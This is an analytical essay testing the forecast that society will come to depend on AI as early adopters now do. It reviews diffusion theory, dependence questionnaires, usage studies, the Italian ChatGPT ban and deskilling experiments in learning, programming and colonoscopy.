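# Using early-adopter behaviour to forecast how society will come to depend on AI

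## The forecast and the argument behind it

Forecasts of how people will live with artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the people who already use it most. Students, young workers and other early users took up chatbots before most of the population did, and many observers treat their habits as a preview of everyone's. Sociologists have studied early users since the 1940s, tracing how new seeds and drugs spread from the first farmers and doctors to use them to the rest. Forecasts about AI usually include the further claim that society will come to depend on the technology as its heaviest young users seem to now.

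Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a much-repeated account of how ChatGPT use differs by age at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in May 2025. In the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), he says that older people use ChatGPT as a replacement for Google, people in their twenties and thirties use it as something like a life adviser, and people in college use it as an operating system, meaning that they connect it to their files and memorise elaborate prompts (the instructions a user types in) or save them to paste in. He added that young people "don't really make life decisions" without asking it. He called the split by age a gross oversimplification and gave no figures for it.

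Altman's remarks about age describe chatbot use in 2025. They become a forecast when combined with a comparison he had made a few minutes earlier, when someone asked why large companies are so slow to change. He answered that people get stuck in their ways too. When the smartphone came out, every child could use it well, while older people took about three years to learn the basics, "and then, of course, people integrate". If chatbots follow the same pattern, 35-year-olds will eventually use them the way 20-year-olds do now. In its written summary of the talk, Sequoia went further than Altman had, claiming that the age patterns "signal how AI integration will evolve".

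David Deming, a labour economist and the dean of Harvard College, based his version of the forecast on a study he did with economists at OpenAI of who uses ChatGPT and for what. According to Harvard Gazette's *The fear*, about 10 percent of the world's adults used ChatGPT in July 2025, and users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of its 2.6 billion daily messages. The scale surprised Deming, who said it suggests "this generation will be truly AI native". His claim is narrower than Altman's because it concerns only the later lives of people who are young now, and it could be true even if their parents never used chatbots. Deming also found the usage "more wholesome and practical" than he had expected, which does not suggest compulsive use.

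The forecast appears in its plainest form in a 2025 essay in the online magazine Psyche, whose author had watched students use chatbots to write difficult messages and work through grief. The essay describes students as "cultural pioneers" and their habits as perhaps an early glimpse of most people's future relationships with these tools. The evidence is a circle of young adults the author knows.

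Other people expect the same thing but fear it, and Altman sometimes does too. In July, at the Federal Reserve's *Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he described AI systems becoming so ingrained in society that people have to rely on them without understanding them. His long-term example was a president of the United States who can do no better than follow ChatGPT's recommendation. For the short term he pointed to young people who say they cannot make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, which he called "a really common thing". *OpenAI's Altman admits the way people might use ChatGPT makes him "uneasy"* (Galbraith, 2025) quotes at length a post he wrote the next month, in which he said he expected, "to some degree", a future where a lot of people trust ChatGPT's advice for their most important decisions. He added that billions of people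 may soon be talking to an AI in this way. Altman can see usage records that outsiders cannot, but he also sells the product, so his expectation that everyone will want it deserves some discount.

### Three things to forecast

These statements treat three separate matters as one: how many people will use AI, what they will use it for, and how hard they would find it to give up. Each can vary without the others. Most households in rich countries own a microwave oven, and most would manage without it after a week of inconvenience. Far fewer people use insulin, but many of them would die without it.

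Altman's description of students who treat ChatGPT as an operating system concerns what they use it for, and Deming's message counts measure how much people use it. The difficulty of giving it up comes up only with the young people who say they cannot decide anything alone, and in a remark in Altman's August post about users who want to step away from ChatGPT but feel they cannot.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) gathered predictions from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist in 18 percent of work hours in the United States and provide daily companionship to 15 percent of adults, about four times and two and a half times the levels at the time. These forecasts cover how much people will use AI and for what, but they don't distinguish workers who could readily go back to working without it from workers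 who have forgotten how.

### Who counts as an early adopter

The technical meaning of "early adopter" comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. His *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983, third edition; first published 1962) studies diffusion, the spread of a new product or practice through a population over time. Rogers starts with the date on which each person first used the innovation. A plot of new users per year usually approaches a bell curve. He cuts this curve at fixed distances from the average date, using the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the dates spread around the average) as the unit.

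| Category | When they adopt | Share of all adopters | Rogers's one-word portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the average date | 2.5% | Venturesome |
| Early adopters | Between two and one standard deviations before | 13.5% | Respectable |
| Early majority | Less than one standard deviation before | 34% | Deliberate |
| Late majority | Less than one standard deviation after | 34% | Skeptical |
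| Laggards | More than one standard deviation after | 16% | Traditional |

The shares are a convention. They are the rounded areas of a bell curve between those cuts, so they are the same for hybrid corn and ChatGPT. The categories leave out people who never adopt, as Rogers admits. They also work best in hindsight, because nobody can calculate the average adoption date until adoption is complete. For example, 10 percent of adults used ChatGPT in July 2025. If every adult eventually uses it, those users were all innovators and early adopters, but if only a fifth of adults ever do, they already included the whole early majority.

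Rogers describes early adopters as respected members of a local community whom neighbours consult before trying something new, which is one reason to expect their habits to spread. They are not especially young. Of 228 studies of age and early adoption, about half found no relationship, 19 percent found that earlier adopters were younger, and 33 percent found that they were older. Chatbots may be an exception. Lake (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Gen Z and millennials are using ChatGPT*, quotes a 2025 OpenAI report according to which college-aged Americans were embracing ChatGPT more than any other kind of user. But that finding covers only one product, and older research does not support a general assumption that early adopters are young.

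Writers on AI mostly use the term more loosely, for anyone who takes up a technology before most of the population does. That covers people with quite different reasons. Some are early by taste: they like new things, can afford a failed experiment, and would have tried whatever came along. Others are early because of their role. Altman told the Federal Reserve audience that ChatGPT's first passionate adopters were students who used it to cheat on finals and papers in December 2022, within weeks of its release. A student with an essay due on Friday need not care about novelty at all. Altman's other example was an Uber driver who had a struggling small business and could not pay for lawyers, customer support or advertising design, and who got ChatGPT to do all of it. He was probably early on both counts. (Innovation researchers have a separate name, lead users, for people who already have a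 need that many others will have later.)

People who adopt early because of their role fit Rogers's account badly. He observed that the first people to adopt an innovation generally need it least, since they tend to be richer and better educated, and that those who need it most adopt it last. The student and the driver adopted early because they needed the help.

The distinction matters for forecasting because people keep their tastes when they change jobs but leave their old roles behind. ChatGPT's traffic dipped in the summer of 2023, and Fortune (2023) connected the dip with the school holidays. It quoted an analysis by Sam Gilbert that used Google searches in the United States to rank homework as the second most common application of ChatGPT. Searches are a rough measure of use, and one summer is limited evidence, but a good part of the early enthusiasm seems to have followed the school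 calendar.

### Use, reliance and dependence

Three words need fixed meanings, and a household's dinners can serve as the example for all of them.

*Use* means having a tool do something, however trivial or infrequent. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken uses it.

*Reliance* means letting a tool do or decide something one would otherwise do or decide oneself. The same cook relies on the chatbot by letting it pick the week's dinners and write the shopping list.

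*Dependence* is reliance that is hard to give up because skills, habits, feelings or institutions have adjusted to it. The cook depends on the chatbot if, two years later, the household has to order takeaway during an outage because nobody there can plan a meal any more.

A company can count how often people use a tool, but message counts can't establish dependence, which is about what would happen if the tool went away. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, makes a similar distinction. Under its coding rules, a hundred-message conversation on a complex task does not count as dependency on its length alone, and neither does consulting AI in many areas of life, so long as the user still functions independently. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a paper on software engineers, sets a lower bar. It defines dependence as functional,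 repeated use that may reduce independent thinking over time, which would include many people who could stop tomorrow.

Altman calls what he sees in young people "emotional over-reliance", which implies that the reliance is a mistake. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes overreliance to misplaced trust and links it to measurable failures of judgement. People can depend on AI without any such failure, for example when a chatbot chooses their dinners and chooses well. Altman worries about that kind of dependence too. He said that living as an AI directs would feel bad and dangerous even if it gave better advice than any human therapist.

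### The argument in five premises

Few people who make the forecast spell out the reasoning. Assembled from their statements, it runs as follows.

1. **What early adopters do now is dependence, or grows into it.** Altman's young people who cannot decide anything without ChatGPT would be dependent already. For the student who merely pastes in saved prompts, the premise is that heavy use hardens into something costly to give up.
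2. **They will keep doing it as their circumstances change.** Deming's phrase "AI native" implies as much. The habits of a 20-year-old with coursework have to survive a job, a family and the end of essays.
3. **Use will spread to most other people.** In OpenAI's *A Commencement Address to the ChatGPT Futures Class of 2026* (2026), the speaker told young users that movements spread when someone sits down with a friend, a colleague or a family member and shows them what is possible. Gizmodo reached a similar conclusion by way of employment: people now aged 14 to 29 will make up more and more of the workforce, so their adoption could set the course for society's.
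4. **Later users will use AI as the first did.** This is the point of the smartphone comparison. A 60-year-old who now types in search queries will in time ask for advice on life decisions, or hand over the files.
5. **A society's dependence is the sum of its members' reliance.** Altman moved from young people who tell ChatGPT everything to a society "collectively deciding" to live as an AI directs, as if the second were the first multiplied.

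Conclusion: society will come to depend on AI much as its early adopters do today.

Each premise has its own kind of evidence, and the following sections test them in turn. The forecast needs all five to be true. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The 80 percent is made up, and the real figures may be higher or lower. The forecast sounds like one observation about students, and most people who make it argue for only one or two of its five premises.

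The conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. Hospitals and banks could reorganise themselves around AI, and society would then depend on it even if nobody's private habits had changed. A forecast based on the students of 2022 could also be too low. Later users may have better products than those students had, or employers who insist on them, and may come to rely on AI more heavily than any early adopter did.

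## What counts as dependence, and whether surveys measure it

Several of the students interviewed for *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* described themselves as dependent on ChatGPT. One, who has it write emails, said "I don't know what I would do without it." Another, whose friends draft emails with it, said "we are utterly dependent on this." Either student may have lost the ability to write emails, or may just find them boring. The forecast's first premise is that early adopters' heavy use already is dependence or becomes dependence, and testing this requires deciding what counts as dependence.

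### Six conditions that go by one name

Writers on AI use "dependence" for at least six different conditions.

| Condition | What it consists of | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Turning to the tool often or for long stretches | Usage records |
| Overreliance | Accepting output that is wrong | Checking the user's decisions against the right answers |
| Loss of skill | Getting worse at something one could do alone, or never learning it | Testing the user without the tool |
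| Emotional attachment | Missing the tool as one would miss a person | The user's reaction when the tool changes or disappears |
| Compulsive use | Carrying on against one's own wish to use it less | Failed attempts to cut down, with harm to sleep, work or relationships |
| Lock-in | Facing costs of leaving that lie outside the user, such as stored files or an employer's procedures | The money and time that leaving would take |

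Loss of skill, emotional attachment, compulsive use and lock-in are forms of dependence because each makes a tool hard to give up. Frequent use and overreliance do not count as dependence. Someone can overrely on a chatbot the first time they use one, by accepting a wrong answer.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot thirty questions a day about recipes, spelling and football, but wouldn't mind going back to a search engine tomorrow. Usage records would put this person among the heaviest users, though they hardly depend on the chatbot. Someone else uses a chatbot once a month to sort receipts and every spring to prepare a tax return, which they used to do by hand and no longer could. A company counting messages would class this person as a light user, but they are dependent on the chatbot, though only for taxes. They are neither compulsive nor overreliant, since they feel no craving and their returns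 may be correct.

People who need glasses are harder to classify. They wear them all day, cannot drive without them and would be upset to lose them. But because their eyesight was already poor, losing the glasses would leave them roughly where they would have been had they never owned a pair, whereas the tax filer would be worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. This comparison distinguishes losing a benefit from having adjusted to a tool. Many early AI users resemble the person with glasses. Without AI, Altman's Uber driver would lose a lot, since he would go back to having no lawyer, but his own abilities would be no weaker than before.

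The comparison is imperfect. Someone who wears glasses may take a job driving a bus, and would then lose their livelihood if they lost the glasses, because their plans had adapted to the glasses even though their eyes had not. The comparison also doesn't settle whether the dependence harms anyone, which needs separate evidence. Most questionnaires on the subject don't separate dependence from harm.

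### How the questionnaires are built

Psychologists who build such a questionnaire, or scale, usually start from a list of addiction symptoms. The most common list, from Mark Griffiths, has six. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), alters their mood, takes more and more to satisfy (tolerance), leaves them miserable when they stop (withdrawal), causes conflict, and draws them back after they quit (relapse). The researchers write statements for each symptom and have a few hundred people rate them. Then they run a factor analysis, which finds the statements people tend to answer alike, and drop those that fit badly. Finally, they check that scores rise and fall with scores on related questionnaires, such as those on loneliness.

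Many of the statements come from questionnaires about something else. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales that researchers had adapted from questionnaires on social media, smartphones and computers, and in one case from a scale of fast food addiction. One popular scale of six statements takes its structure from the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. People rate each statement from "very rarely" to "very often". The statements include "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" (*Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*) and "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more" (*Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*), where GAI stands for generative AI.

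The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has similar origins. Its developers based it on internet gaming disorder, which the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists as a condition needing more research. The manual's proposed criteria require at least five of nine symptoms within a year, plus significant impairment or distress. The developers tested the scale's 11 statements on 1,040 adults in Taiwan, according to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a May 2026 review that counted at least seven such instruments.

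For *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 64 Chinese college students to rate from 1 to 9 how dependent they felt on chatbots, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. They wrote 51 statements based on the interviews and older scales. These fell under eight headings, including "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing" (letting the AI do one's thinking). They then used 547 students' answers to cut the list to 20 statements under four headings: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 6.

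It matters for the forecast that the team based its idea of dependence on students who already called themselves dependent, and that nobody checked whether they were. It also matters that cognitive outsourcing, the heading closest to loss of skill, did not remain a separate category after the factor analysis. What remains of it is part of "negative impact", together with quarrels and social withdrawal. A student whose mood improves after using a chatbot gets a higher dependence score for it. The "withdrawal" category covers unpleasant feelings when the network fails or the server crashes, which are familiar to anyone who has lost a connection shortly before a deadline.

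Fewer studies set a cut-off than the word "addiction" would suggest. Both papers quoted above for the six-statement scale only averaged the answers. Chen and colleagues called dependence among their students "relatively high" without naming a score above which a student counts as dependent. Researchers who do set a cut-off often count symptoms. Under a common rule for the Bergen scale, anyone who answers "sometimes" or more often to at least four of the six statements counts as addicted.

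Many scales also add different things together. *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* used the total score from eight statements, which covered problems including compulsive checking, overreliance, reduced independent thinking, emotional dependence and excessive time. A student who uses AI compulsively can therefore get the same score as one who has stopped thinking for themselves. Dagnino and colleagues compared the statements in each study they examined with what the study was supposed to be about. Of the seven studies framed around cognitive overreliance, two used statements that captured it, and three measured compulsive use instead. Of the six on emotional dependence, only one clearly measured it.

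The tax filer would score close to the minimum on most of these scales. People who need glasses would score fairly high on withdrawal if they answered the same statements about their glasses.

### Addicted to one's friends

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to treating chatbot use as an addiction. They counted at least four ChatGPT addiction scales at the time, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning before calling a behaviour an addiction, and that studies of chatbots have not produced this evidence. They worry that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

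The criteria borrowed from addiction research can mislead when applied to AI use. A heroin user needs a larger dose because the body has adapted to the drug, but someone who uses a chatbot more this year than last may have found new uses for it, or the product may have improved. Preoccupation is a bad sign in a gambler, but a programmer may think about a programming tool all day because the job requires it.

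Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) had already made the point about social media in a satirical study, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They reworded well-known questionnaires on social media addiction to ask about spending time with friends in person, then ran the usual validation tests on the result. In a sample of 807 people, the statements fell into three sensible factors, and scores stayed stable over four weeks and correlated with personality traits in plausible ways. Under the usual scoring rules, 69 percent of the sample counted as addicted to their friends.

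The joke questionnaire about friends undermines the standard defence of a new scale, that it is consistent, stable and sensibly correlated with other scales. It passed all those tests, yet it measured something most people would call a social life. This does not prove that nobody has a problem with social media or chatbots. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scale's internal consistency and structure on 19,484 Chinese pupils in Grades 4 to 9, but even a sample that large could not show whether high scorers had a problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the parent scales, using an international survey of schoolchildren.

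Defenders of the scales reply that ignoring a real problem can do as much damage as inventing one, and that researchers cannot gather evidence of harm without some instrument for finding the people at risk. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, argue that chatbots have features that invite dependence, such as personalised replies and emotional validation. Some evidence does not rely on questionnaires. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites an experiment with young adults in Bogotá in which, under certain conditions, AI tools had more reinforcing value than money. But people can prefer a reward to a small sum of money without being addicted to it.

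Chen and colleagues offer the most direct reply to the objection that these scales only measure enthusiasm. In a sample of 892 students, those who scored higher on their scale tended to report worse sleep, more trouble with friends, family and studies, and more depression, anxiety and stress. This held after they controlled for how long, how often and for how many years the students had used AI, whereas the link should have disappeared if the scale only measured enthusiasm. The result is useful but weaker than it seems. The students answered everything at the same time, so the study can't show which came first. The scale also includes statements about conflict with friends and other activities, so its link with trouble with friends is partly built in.

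Ali (2025), who builds such scales and co-authored *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, partly agrees with the critics. Ali and colleagues presented a new 12-statement scale, LLM-D12, and called the reuse of classic addiction symptoms a conceptual limitation. One part of the scale covers relying on a chatbot for decisions and thinking, and the other covers treating it as a companion. They accept that a high score does not necessarily mean anything is wrong.

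The critics have a strong case against the word "addiction" and against any headline about what percentage of students are addicted to ChatGPT. But their argument weakens the forecast less, because the forecast is only about dependence, and someone can depend on a tool without any symptoms of addiction.

### Surveys that follow the same people

In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, using a scale adapted from one for smartphone addiction. They classed 17 percent as dependent on AI in the first wave and 24 percent in the second. Both waves were over by September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the respondents were early users.

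They mainly wanted to know whether dependence or distress comes first. They used each pupil's scores from both waves to test whether AI dependence in the first predicted anxiety and depression in the second, and vice versa, allowing for where the pupil had started. Anxious and depressed pupils tended to become more dependent on AI, but dependent pupils did not tend to become more anxious or depressed. Using AI to escape and for company helped explain the link, while using it for entertainment or to get things done did not.

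If that holds more widely, a high rate of dependence among early users would partly reflect who they were, and it would carry over to later users only to the extent that they have the same troubles. Two waves of data and a smartphone scale are thin evidence for this, and the doubts about cut-offs also apply to the percentages.

Better evidence has been slow to arrive. A September 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, still described long-term evidence on adolescents as "especially limited". University students have been studied more. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, from August 2026, examines whether dependence goes with later distress, without assuming that dependence causes it. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, from October 2026, uses three waves and improves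 on most scales by separating frequent use, which may be productive, from insecurity without the AI's reassurance. But its model fixes the order in advance, with dependence followed by avoidance of difficult feelings and then anxiety, so the study is poorly suited to detecting whether the anxiety came first.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The largest experiment on the subject came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,539 US adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished. Their average age was about 40, and nearly half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week.

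The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. Participants typed, spoke to a voice with a professional manner, or spoke to a warmer, more expressive one. Each day they discussed a personal topic, an impersonal one, or whatever they liked. Four questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use (with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale) and emotional dependence. For emotional dependence, the researchers took statements about craving another person and reworded them to be about a chatbot, roughly the reverse of the rewording in the friend questionnaire.

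Dependence scores started very low. After a week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and problematic use averaged 1.20, where 1 is the minimum. With time spent held constant, people who spoke to the expressive voice finished 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than those who typed, contrary to the expectation that a humanlike voice would be more harmful.

Time spent seemed to matter about as much. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, emotional dependence at the end was 0.10 points higher and problematic use 0.04 points higher, while people were slightly lonelier and saw slightly less of others. The difference in emotional dependence is small, about a seventh of the spread between participants in the first week. Longer use may not have caused any of these differences, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot but let participants choose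 how long to talk beyond the daily five minutes. People who were growing attached may have talked longer because of it.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season could explain why average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the heaviest user about 28, far below the two hours or more that over half of Chen's students reported. Four weeks of such light use provide little evidence about the effects of years of heavy use.

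Two of the smaller findings are relevant to the forecast. Older participants ended up slightly more emotionally dependent than younger ones, which doesn't fit the idea that dependence is mainly a habit of the young, although the difference was tiny and the analysis exploratory. Among people who talked for longer, those given impersonal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own. Fang and colleagues suggest that some users may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving without forming much of a bond with it. Students who use ChatGPT for coursework seem more like these users than like people who fall in love with a companion app.

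### A small group of heavy users

The companion paper covers people using ChatGPT as they please, which the trial did not. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. These signs included affection, pet names, loneliness and hints that the user depended on the model for emotional support. The team compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day.

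The signs were more common among power users, but very unevenly spread. Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers rarely or never, typically in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 replies, power users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. These survey figures are rough because people chose whether to respond.

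The trial data showed the same pattern. When Phang and colleagues sorted the 981 participants into tenths by total time spent, the heaviest-using groups showed significant increases in emotional dependence and problematic use and a significant drop in socialising. Across all participants, time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

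A tenth of an already extreme group is a small fraction of all users, so emotional dependence of this kind was not typical even of the people most devoted to the product. It could still be a serious problem. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users when the paper came out, and if only one in a thousand were dependent in this way (an invented figure), that would be 400,000 people. Even then, these early adopters could be a poor guide to how AI will affect everyone else. A survey of typical users could make the opposite error and miss the group altogether.

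Heavy use might also grow into dependence later, and the records allow a limited test of that. Phang and colleagues followed the power users for up to three months and fitted a trend line for each person with at least 14 days of use. The emotional signs stayed flat or declined for most people. They rose for a minority, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives had caused the rise. Three months is short, and voice conversations are a poor place to look for students who have ChatGPT plan all their essays. The classifiers detected only emotional signs, so they could not distinguish a user who had forgotten how to plan an essay from one who still could.

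## What happens when the tool is taken away

The most direct way to find out whether someone has forgotten how to plan an essay is to take the chatbot away and ask for an essay plan. A bad plan proves little by itself, because the person may never have been good at planning. Researchers need to compare it with the same person's work before the chatbot, or with the work of similar people who never had one. The same comparison distinguishes a tax filer who has lost a skill from a person with glasses, who already saw poorly without them.

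Questions about how often people use AI, and records of that use, can't show how they perform without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the stock–formation gap. Usage records show people applying skills they already have, but reveal little about whether they are acquiring new ones. For example, two competitive programmers can submit the same AI-assisted solution when one practised with the AI's help and the other skipped the practice. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website, and checked which of them got into in-person contests that forbid AI. The results fit the idea that these contests let in people who add AI to their practice and keep out those who replace practice with it. But Yao did not assign anyone to either habit, so stronger programmers may simply have used AI more wisely.

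People who do worse after an AI tool is taken away haven't always lost a skill. Someone who planned the day around a chatbot needs time to find another way of working, and may do worse for a while than a person who never expected help. That disruption should fade within days, whereas a lost skill has to be relearned. The timing of the test therefore matters, and most researchers have tested people within minutes of removing the tool.

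### Italy's ban and other interruptions

On 1 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns, which created an early test of what happens when people lose access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also turned to tools for bypassing censorship, so some of the recovery may have come from people who had regained access.

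A larger study by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers over 36,000 GitHub users and got a different result. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban was also incomplete, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. Italian developers complained online that ChatGPT had become essential to their daily routine, but they could not have forgotten how to program in the four months since its release, so if the ban lowered output, it did so by interrupting their work.

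Later studies of interruptions have the same limit. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on diaries that ten knowledge workers, all frequent chatbot users, kept during four days without chatbots. Their work suffered, though some found they preferred some aspects of working unaided. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* covers Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, and most people who post about an outage are bothered by it. Neither study has a comparison group, and both are better evidence of annoyance than of lost ability.

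### Learning with help, then working alone

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on taking an AI tool away. It took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty mathematics classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

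The researchers varied only how the classes practised. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold answers. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

During practice, pupils without AI scored 28 out of 100 on average. Pupils using GPT Base scored 14 points higher, and those using GPT Tutor scored 36 points higher. In the exam, pupils who had practised without AI scored 32. Those who had used GPT Base scored about 5 points lower, which most reports of the study give as 17 percent, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the first group.

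Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a crutch, because its errors on a practice problem did little to explain who failed the matching exam problem. Those errors were common. When the researchers sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only about half the time. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had. This is a further reason to distrust questionnaires that ask people to rate their own dependence.

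The exam came straight after the practice, so the study measures what pupils learned in an hour and can't show whether the gap lasted. These pupils had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one, which counts as dependence only if they go on needing the chatbot for that kind of problem.

Adults show something similar on easier material. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked through fractions or reading questions, some of them with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant was then removed without warning for the last three questions. In the first trial, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of those questions, compared with 74 percent for people who had not. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved too few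 practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying. The second trial screened people beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent. In the reading trial it was 76 versus 89 percent.

AI users also skipped more questions, although the difference in the second trial was small enough to be due to chance. People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the trials must be measuring something other than lost knowledge, probably a mixture of less warm-up and less willingness to try. Participants were paid the same whatever they answered and could skip without penalty, so some may have stopped trying just because they were irritated. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say it is unknown whether the effect would last a few hours.

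*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in professional work. It gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, and on the quiz it trailed most in finding errors in code. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

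Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
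| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people in the lower half of the table did about as well as those without AI, or better. The groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the table can't prove that asking for explanations protects anyone. But the two people who scored 86 percent and the four who scored 39 percent began in much the same way, by having the assistant write the code, so a count of requests would reveal little.

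Some students learn more with a chatbot and keep most of that advantage after it is taken away. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked 211 undergraduates to spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those allowed ChatGPT scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56 percent. A week later, again without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead. This is the opposite of the Turkish result, although the chatbot in that study also lacked safeguards.

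The college students used ChatGPT differently from the Turkish pupils. They mostly asked it to explain things, and used the time they saved on drafting to read and search. Those who had it write for them produced better essays on the day, but the advantage was gone a week later. The gains tended to be larger among students with better grades. Contractor and Reyes also studied only one kind of assignment at one college, and a student using ChatGPT to get through a problem set at midnight may behave more like the Turkish pupils.

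### Doctors with decades of practice

All these people were learning something or doing a small task. The main evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the clinics switched it on or off depending on the date.

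The study covered only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so if AI caused the fall, their experience did not protect them.

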